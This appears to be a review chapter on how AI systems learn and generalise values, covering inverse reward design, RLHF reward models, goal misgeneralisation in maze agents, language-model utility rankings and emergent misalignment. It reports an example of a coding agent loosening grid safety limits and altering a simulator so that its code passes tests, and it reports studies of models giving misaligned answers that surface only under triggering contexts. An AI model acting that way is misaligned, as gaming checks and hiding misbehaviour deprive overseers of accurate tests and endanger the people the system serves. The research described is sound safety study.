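Inverse Reward Design tested its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland, with no lava in the training maps and 5 percent lava in the test maps. Robots that combined the method with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that followed the stated reward literally. In another version, two sensors always agreed in training, but in the test one mistook lava for the target and the other mistook it for grass. The robots that planned for the worst case went to a target that both sensors recognised.

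The method also helped when the robot had no separate feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It was less successful when the stated reward depended on a classifier's labels. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the robot then reasoned from the wrong label.

### The price of caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-case planner avoids a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. If the gold might be worth −10, the planner ignores the possibility that it is worth +1,000. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the hypotheses. Taken literally, this could be even more restrictive. It could rule out an object worth 10, 20 or 30 depending on the hypothesis, because the object's value varies as much as the lava's, even though it is good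 under every hypothesis.

Caution works best when a familiar alternative is available, like the path round the lava. Suppose every street in a city has a different unfamiliar surface, each with a worst case of −10. A worst-case planner has no reason to prefer one surface to another, and if staying where it is scores 0, it never sets off. Even if its building catches fire and staying scores −5, it stays, because −5 is better than −10. Its preferences between novel outcomes depend entirely on the lowest values in its prior. If a designer lowered the worst case for cobblestones to −11, the planner would choose asphalt over cobblestones, even though no one had learned anything about either surface.

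The planner's choice also depends on what it treats as zero. Going round the lava scored 0 in the table. If crossing scores 0 instead, going round is worth 8, −2 or −12 under the three hypotheses. The worst case for going round is now −12, so under the same cautious rule the robot crosses, even though only the point of comparison has changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by comparing each route with the robot's typical experience in training. They think this worked because the test maps, unlike the unfamiliar city, still contained routes much like the training ones.

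They also compared two ways of finding the worst case from a sample of possible reward functions. The robot could look for the single function that made its whole route worst, or pick the worst function separately for each step. Choosing per step was considerably more reliable. With two dangerous terrains, for instance, it works if one sampled function penalises one terrain and another function penalises the other, whereas the whole-route method needs a single function that penalises both. But choosing per step is also more pessimistic, because it can combine penalties that don't occur together in any one function, so the robot will plan as if lava and ice were both bad even when they can't both be.

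Asking Alice would avoid many of these problems, but the robot needs a suitable hypothesis before it can ask a useful question. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the robot has a prior over true rewards and can update it, at least approximately. The 2017 paper notes that the prior must also include a reward close to the true one. If the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue levels, and every reward it considered were a weighted sum of these, probably none would match Alice's preferences. The worst case it planned for would then come from a set of wrong rewards.

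### Rewards learned from comparisons

Developers of language models commonly train a *reward model* on people's choices instead of writing a reward function. A person sees two responses and picks the better one. The reward model, a neural network, learns to score each response so that the Boltzmann rule, with a β of 1, predicts these choices. If one response scores 2 points more than the other, the rule predicts that the person will pick it 88 percent of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

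The reward model can score any response, including kinds that nobody has compared. Suppose the accurate answer in every training comparison was also the longer one. A network that adds 2 points for accuracy and one that adds 2 points for length would predict these choices equally well. But if a short, accurate answer is compared with a long, inaccurate one, the first network gives the accurate answer an 88 percent chance of winning and the second gives it 12 percent. As with the two doors, more data of the original kind wouldn't distinguish them, so predicting such comparisons well is weak evidence that a model will judge unfamiliar prompts or styles correctly.

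Inverse reward design would keep both possibilities open, because it accounts for which rewards the training situations could have distinguished. An ordinary reward model gives a single score, which doesn't show whether it is based on thousands of similar comparisons or none. Training several networks and looking for disagreement may not reveal this uncertainty, because separately trained networks can all rely on the same misleading feature, as the experiments with waterbirds and landbirds showed.

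### Judging what one has misunderstood

People can also misjudge the behaviour they are shown. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which developers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the system had known what the evaluators believed, it could have taken their approval as evidence that they valued grasping.

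Like many IRL methods, Lang and Forré's theory treats value as a weighted sum of features. An outcome's true value depends on the features it has, while the person's feedback depends on the features she believes it has. Given both sets of features, the system can infer her weights from her feedback.

In their example, a child scores four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Child's score |
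|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together give non-linear storytelling a weight of 2 and moral lessons a weight of −1. The other two stories then give rule-breaking a weight of −2 and scariness a weight of 1. A new story that is scary and non-linear but has no moral should therefore score 3, although the child has never heard one like it.

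Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the value of every outcome if each outcome's true features can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the features the person believed she saw. When nothing else restricts the weights, this condition is also necessary. Extra knowledge can replace some of the feedback. For example, the weight of scariness would be unknown without story 3, but if one knew that the child liked scariness exactly as much as she disliked moral lessons, the weight would have to be 1.

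The condition depends on what people believe, so inference can still be possible when they make mistakes. Suppose an evaluator gives working code 1 point and takes off 5 for a security vulnerability. She fails to notice the vulnerability in one program and gives it 1. If she never notices a vulnerability in any program, a system cannot learn the penalty from her scores, and a reward that favours vulnerabilities would fit them perfectly. If she does notice one in a second program and gives it −4, a system that knows her beliefs can infer the 5-point penalty and work out that the first program is also worth −4.

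This result is attractive because it doesn't require people to understand everything an AI system does. But the system needs a list of the features that matter to the person and a record of what she believed about each example. If the next story contains a feature missing from the list, such as a talking dog, the system can't learn its weight from the child's scores. A single feature called "goodness" could satisfy the formal definition, but to measure it the system would already need the values it is supposed to learn.

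Lang and Forré recognise that it is unrealistic to know people's beliefs exactly. They prove that a less exact model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity within the less exact model. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain many human concepts. They have not yet tested this theoretical proposal on real feedback.

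### How much a designer would have to communicate

Even feedback without misunderstandings might not be enough if a system needs a great deal of it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which specifying a safe objective takes an enormous amount of information. They assume that:

- The designer gives the agent a fixed reward function before the agent learns about its environment, and this function depends only on outcomes.
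- The agent then learns how its environment works and finds the plan with the highest expected reward.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one gives no information about another. Knowing what the agent can bring about also gives no information about which outcomes are good.

They compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something no person would want. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold t somewhere between these two levels. Their first theorem gives the minimum information the reward function must contain about the designer's values to keep average performance at or above t:

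information ≥ (1/p) × D(t ‖ q).

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities t and q. Active inference also uses this divergence to measure risk. The number q is the average true value from maximising the best reward chosen without any information, plus half a standard deviation.

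If t is 0.5 and q is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must communicate at least 2.3 million bits. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so this would take over two million comparisons, which is laborious but possible. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice, because safe outcomes may be much rarer than q = 0.01 suggests. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, and so must identify many safe alternatives.

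Generalisation would be impossible if the values of all outcomes were independent, so the second theorem groups outcomes into known clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same value, and values are independent across clusters. The value of a novel outcome is therefore known immediately if its cluster is familiar, but experience provides no information about it otherwise. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in the most attainable cluster.

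Clustering outcomes could greatly reduce the information needed. If each cluster contained a thousand outcomes, and each outcome independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, p would rise to almost one in a thousand and the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this would happen because they think similar outcomes are usually attainable or unattainable together, in which case grouping them hardly changes p.

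They admit that real values are unlikely to fit the cluster assumption exactly, and leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. The independence between clusters seems the most doubtful part, because shared properties can connect outcomes in different clusters. An ice storm, a hacked control room and a failed transformer have little in common, but someone who dislikes blackouts can judge all three by how likely they are to cause one. If a few basic values and a good world model determine the value of most outcomes, the designer may need to communicate much less than the theorem requires.

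This could still go wrong, as in Marklund and colleagues' example of a coding agent that manages an energy grid. The agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer would object to both changes because they make a catastrophic blackout more likely, but the reward function doesn't account for that risk. The designer could penalize each change after discovering it, but couldn't list every such trick in advance.

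The theorems don't cover every AI system. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system that isn't explicitly maximising anything. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a reward function with very little information can be useful if the designer limits how strongly the agent optimises it. The theorems also don't apply to a system that keeps updating its objective after deployment, as Dewey's agent does. The robot in the cooperative game stops updating once it works alone, and then maximises a single average reward. A system that continues to learn can ask about lava when it first sees some, but it must have no incentive to choose questions that are likely to get favourable answers.

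## How trained systems rank outcomes outside their training

A system can learn to pursue a different outcome from the one its designer rewarded, even if the designer rewarded the right one, because several goals can fit the same training. Tests on unfamiliar outcomes can show which ranking the system has learned.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; presented at a conference in 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*. In the paper's definition, an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue some other goal. In the best-known example, the CoinRun agent kept running to the right after the coin had moved, although only the coin had ever earned it a reward. An agent that fell into the lava because it had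 never learned to jump would have shown a failure of capability instead.

When just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Varying the position helps for the same reason that swapping the rooms helped the observer of the two doors. But someone has to realise before training that the coin and its position are the features to separate.

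An agent can also learn to value a means as an end. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which took one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

In another test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. It had extended its preference by colour rather than shape, although its rewards had given it no reason to favour either.

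### Choices between unfamiliar objects

The gem and the line allow only one comparison. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, mapped much larger rankings. They trained agents in mazes of 8 by 8 squares, which the agents saw as images. An agent gained 1 point for reaching a goal object, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other step. The 12 goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

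Brown and Young trained one agent on each object. They then copied each agent and trained the copies further on one of the eight red or black objects, which produced another 96 agents. A further 190 agents had a distractor, a second object that had no effect on reward, in the maze during some of their training.

For the test, the researchers added green and two new shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond. This gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They placed each agent in 100 mazes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any. (Green wasn't new to every agent, because some had met green distractors.)

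They then asked whether one score per object could explain an agent's choices. Under the Boltzmann rule, the difference between two objects' scores determines the odds of choosing one over the other. If an agent chooses a red ring over a green cross at odds of 3 to 1, and the green cross over a black circle at 2 to 1, the rule implies that it chooses the ring over the circle at 6 to 1. If an agent's choices were far from consistent with this rule, the scores would not be useful for describing them.

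Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. The agents could easily have behaved erratically, since none had ever received a reward for choosing a green circle over a black plus.

However, each object appears in 23 pairs, so when the researchers held out a quarter of the pairs, each object's score was still based on about 17. The result shows that an agent's choices among unfamiliar objects mostly fit a single ranking, but not that anyone could have predicted the ranking before testing the agent. A consistent ranking may also differ from the one the designer intended. A designer who wanted red things and happened to train an agent on red crosses could get an agent that reliably prefers crosses of any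 colour to red rings.

### What the agents carried over

To see what the rankings depended on, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature. Shape generally mattered more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. One exception was an agent trained on red diamonds, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of any colour, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

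Agents trained in two stages often kept values from the first stage. An agent that learned to pursue a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. Agents also pursued more kinds of object if their goals had included a wider variety of features.

Values learned earlier could prevent new ones from forming. When an agent trained on a red diamond was then trained on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but it learned to value crosses far less than an agent that started with the red cross. The order of training therefore mattered when the two goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

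### Simulating how the values form

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's ranking from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with ten numbers, and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

1. It gives each object the value V = φ · Sw. Here w is the list of ten numbers, φ marks the object's colour and shape, and S is a *saliency matrix*, which determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.
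2. It turns values into choices. The probabilities of reaching object a, object b or neither are proportional to exp(V_a), exp(V_b) and 1.
3. It simulates a stage of training by changing w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(p) measures how uncertain the agent's success is. A larger τ represents a less effective agent.
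4. If there is a second stage, it starts from the values that the first stage produced.
5. It compares the predicted choices with the real ones and adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error. All 298 agents share these 57 fitted quantities.

Without a distractor, the simulated training has a simple result. The slope of p + τh(p) with respect to p is 1 − τV, where V is the goal's value, so training raises the goal's value until it reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a value of 1.43 and an 81 percent chance of reaching the goal. Every other object's value changes by

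[1/τ − V(goal)] × K(object, goal) / K(goal, goal),

where V(goal) is the goal's value before the stage begins, and K measures how similar two objects are according to S. The fraction is the share of the goal's gain that passes to the other object.

If all values start at 0 and each stage runs to completion, Brown and Young's fitted figures imply these values:

| Training | Red cross | Blue cross | Red ring | Blue diamond |
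|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.43 | 0.90 | 0.35 | −0.12 |
| Red diamond | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.43 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

An agent trained only on red crosses values a blue cross above a red ring. If it learns red diamonds first, it already values a red cross at 0.60 when training on red crosses begins, largely because the cross is red. Training then has to add only 0.83 instead of 1.43, so crosses in general gain less value. The agent ends up preferring both a red ring and a blue diamond to a blue cross, although its latest training rewarded it only for reaching a cross.

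Brown and Young compare this to conditioning in animals. An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the food no longer surprises it. Similarly, an agent that already values a goal for its colour has little reason to learn to value its shape.

### How well the method predicts

Brown and Young measured prediction error with the same kind of divergence that active inference uses for risk. Predicting equal probabilities for every result gave an average error of 0.368, while their method gave 0.153 on agents it had not been fitted to. A version that considered only the last stage of training had an error of 0.207, so the earlier stage mattered. The order of the stages had a real effect, but it explained little of the overall variation, since a version that included both stages and ignored their order had an error of 0.155.

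After Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. Its error was 0.185, about half the error from assigning equal probabilities. When they fitted it to all the data, it picked the preferred object in 87.71 percent of clear cases. This falls to 79.03 percent when counting only the episodes in which the agent reached an object. Both figures come from the data used for fitting, so they probably slightly overstate the method's accuracy.

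Some of the remaining error comes from treating an object's value as the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Brown and Young calculated that the lowest possible error with such a sum, even fitted separately to each agent's choices, was 0.125, compared with 0.092 when each object had its own score. So some agents must have valued certain combinations at more or less than the sum of their features, as the walker did with shade and a café.

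The method also needs data about new features. It can predict how a new agent will value a hollow diamond because S includes an entry for hollow diamonds, which Brown and Young fitted by watching other agents choose. S would have no entry for an orange star, which nobody had tested. The method therefore uses some agents' experience to predict other agents' preferences, somewhat as Spotify does with listeners, but some agent must still have that experience first.

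Brown and Young call their setting a toy and acknowledge that they used one training algorithm, one type of network, one kind of task and a single run for each training history. They attribute the importance of shape to the type of network. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, colour mattered more than shape, so a developer couldn't safely assume either result for a new system. The more general finding, that a system's training history affects its preferences in a structured way, seems more likely to hold elsewhere, but experiments in mazes alone can't establish that.

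### Asking language models to choose

Language models have read about far more outcomes than a maze agent ever sees, but their developers haven't told them how to rank most of these outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how 23 models rank outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They usually repeated each question ten times, and they averaged over both orders of the options.

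With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about a selection. They concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in value or had appeared in few questions. They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the formula predicts that the model will choose the better one 84 percent of the time.

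Larger models fitted this description better. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed cycles, compared with the quarter expected if every choice were random. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, including policies and lives saved in different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

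No developer is likely to have wanted some of these rankings. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The model also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They calculated such exchange rates by fitting the curve a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country. If a is 0.5 for both countries, a gap of only 1.15 between their values of b produces a rate of ten to one. A fairly modest difference in utility can therefore look enormous when expressed as a ratio, but the direction of the difference is still troubling.

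Mazeika and colleagues also showed that training can change how a model ranks outcomes. They used another language model to simulate a citizens' assembly and trained a small model on the assembly's preferences, which raised the small model's agreement with the assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 percent on new questions. But the new questions seem to have compared outcomes that were already in the training questions. There were 373 outcomes and 10,196 training questions, so each outcome appeared in about 55 questions on average. As with the maze agents' scores, the test mostly required the model to combine known rankings of familiar outcomes.

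### When the wording changes

A ranking is less useful if it depends on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this dependence by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them and relabelling the options. GPT-4o's rankings stayed highly correlated across these changes, as did those of its smaller version.

The order of the options sometimes affected the answer. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model always answers "A" when it is indifferent but has to choose. The example supports this conclusion, as does the finding that averaging over both orders improved the fit for many models.

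In a case study in *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave models the option to answer that they were indifferent, and report that Mazeika and colleagues' high-level findings did not replicate. They also gave five leading models 180 survey questions about values, varying only whether the answers ran from high to low or low to high and whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

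The two sets of checks don't strictly contradict each other, because a translated question still forces the model to choose. A very slight leaning can decide every answer when the model has to pick, but disappear when it can answer "neither". The resulting order may be stable under rewording and still be a poor measure of how much the model would give up for one outcome over another.

Questions about amounts reveal more inconsistency. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. If a model estimates that the person would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both tickets cost the same, the second would have to become $100 cheaper before the person was indifferent between them. A model that answers $40 when asked directly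 for that discount has given answers that no single utility function can produce.

Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies of this kind even after averaging over repeated answers. Their models were judging someone else's preferences, so the result doesn't directly refute Mazeika and colleagues. But it shows that a model could rank the same flight first in both formats and still be inconsistent about how much better it is. An assistant would need a consistent estimate of that difference to decide whether the better flight was worth an extra $70.

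### Rankings that don't motivate

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as people usually do. They asked their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other language models then compared the texts without being shown what the sponsor had promised.

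The texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, because texts written after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8 percent. The promised outcome could also matter, since texts written for a plainly harmful one won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with texts for which no sponsor had promised anything.

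So a model's ranking can predict its next choice between two descriptions without working as an incentive. This makes the rates at which GPT-4o trades lives less alarming but still relevant. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did affect their advice on donations and which requests they refused. A system that allocates resources makes choices of that kind, and how well it writes is irrelevant to them.

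The best evidence about what a model will do may come from choices that resemble the real task. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results and inferred their preferences from those choices. The inferred preferences described the models' actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated.

### Narrow training with broad effects

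Brown and Young's agents acquired new preferences when trained on a second goal. Language models can also change how they respond on topics unrelated to their new training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. On eight selected open questions that had nothing to do with programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. In the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the researchers report rates of up to 50 percent.

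In a control experiment, the users in the training examples said that they needed insecure code for a class on computer security, and training on the same code didn't produce the effect. This suggests that the insecure code alone wasn't responsible. The model apparently learned from what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it. Without the explanation about a class, the examples fitted both "write insecure code" and "be the sort of assistant that harms people", much as the ten trips through the right-hand door fitted both seeking food and turning right.

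Researchers at OpenAI found some evidence for this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared the model's internal activity before and after such training and identified a pattern associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's usual behaviour.

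A model often learns a broad lesson from its examples when a narrow one would also fit them. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can learn the narrow lesson if the training penalises changes in its behaviour elsewhere. Without that penalty it tends to learn the broad one, apparently because the broad one fits the training data more efficiently and is more stable. If this explanation is right, the model extends its behaviour in whichever way is easiest for it to represent, and its developers' intentions have no influence unless they build them into the training.

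Betley and colleagues measured answers to questions, not a full ranking of outcomes, so their results don't show whether the new behaviour amounts to a coherent set of preferences. Developers also can't use these results to tell when the problem has gone. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Misalignment* that common remedies can hide the effect, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. A model might then answer every ordinary test question as its developers intended, and give harmful answers only in contexts that resemble its earlier training.
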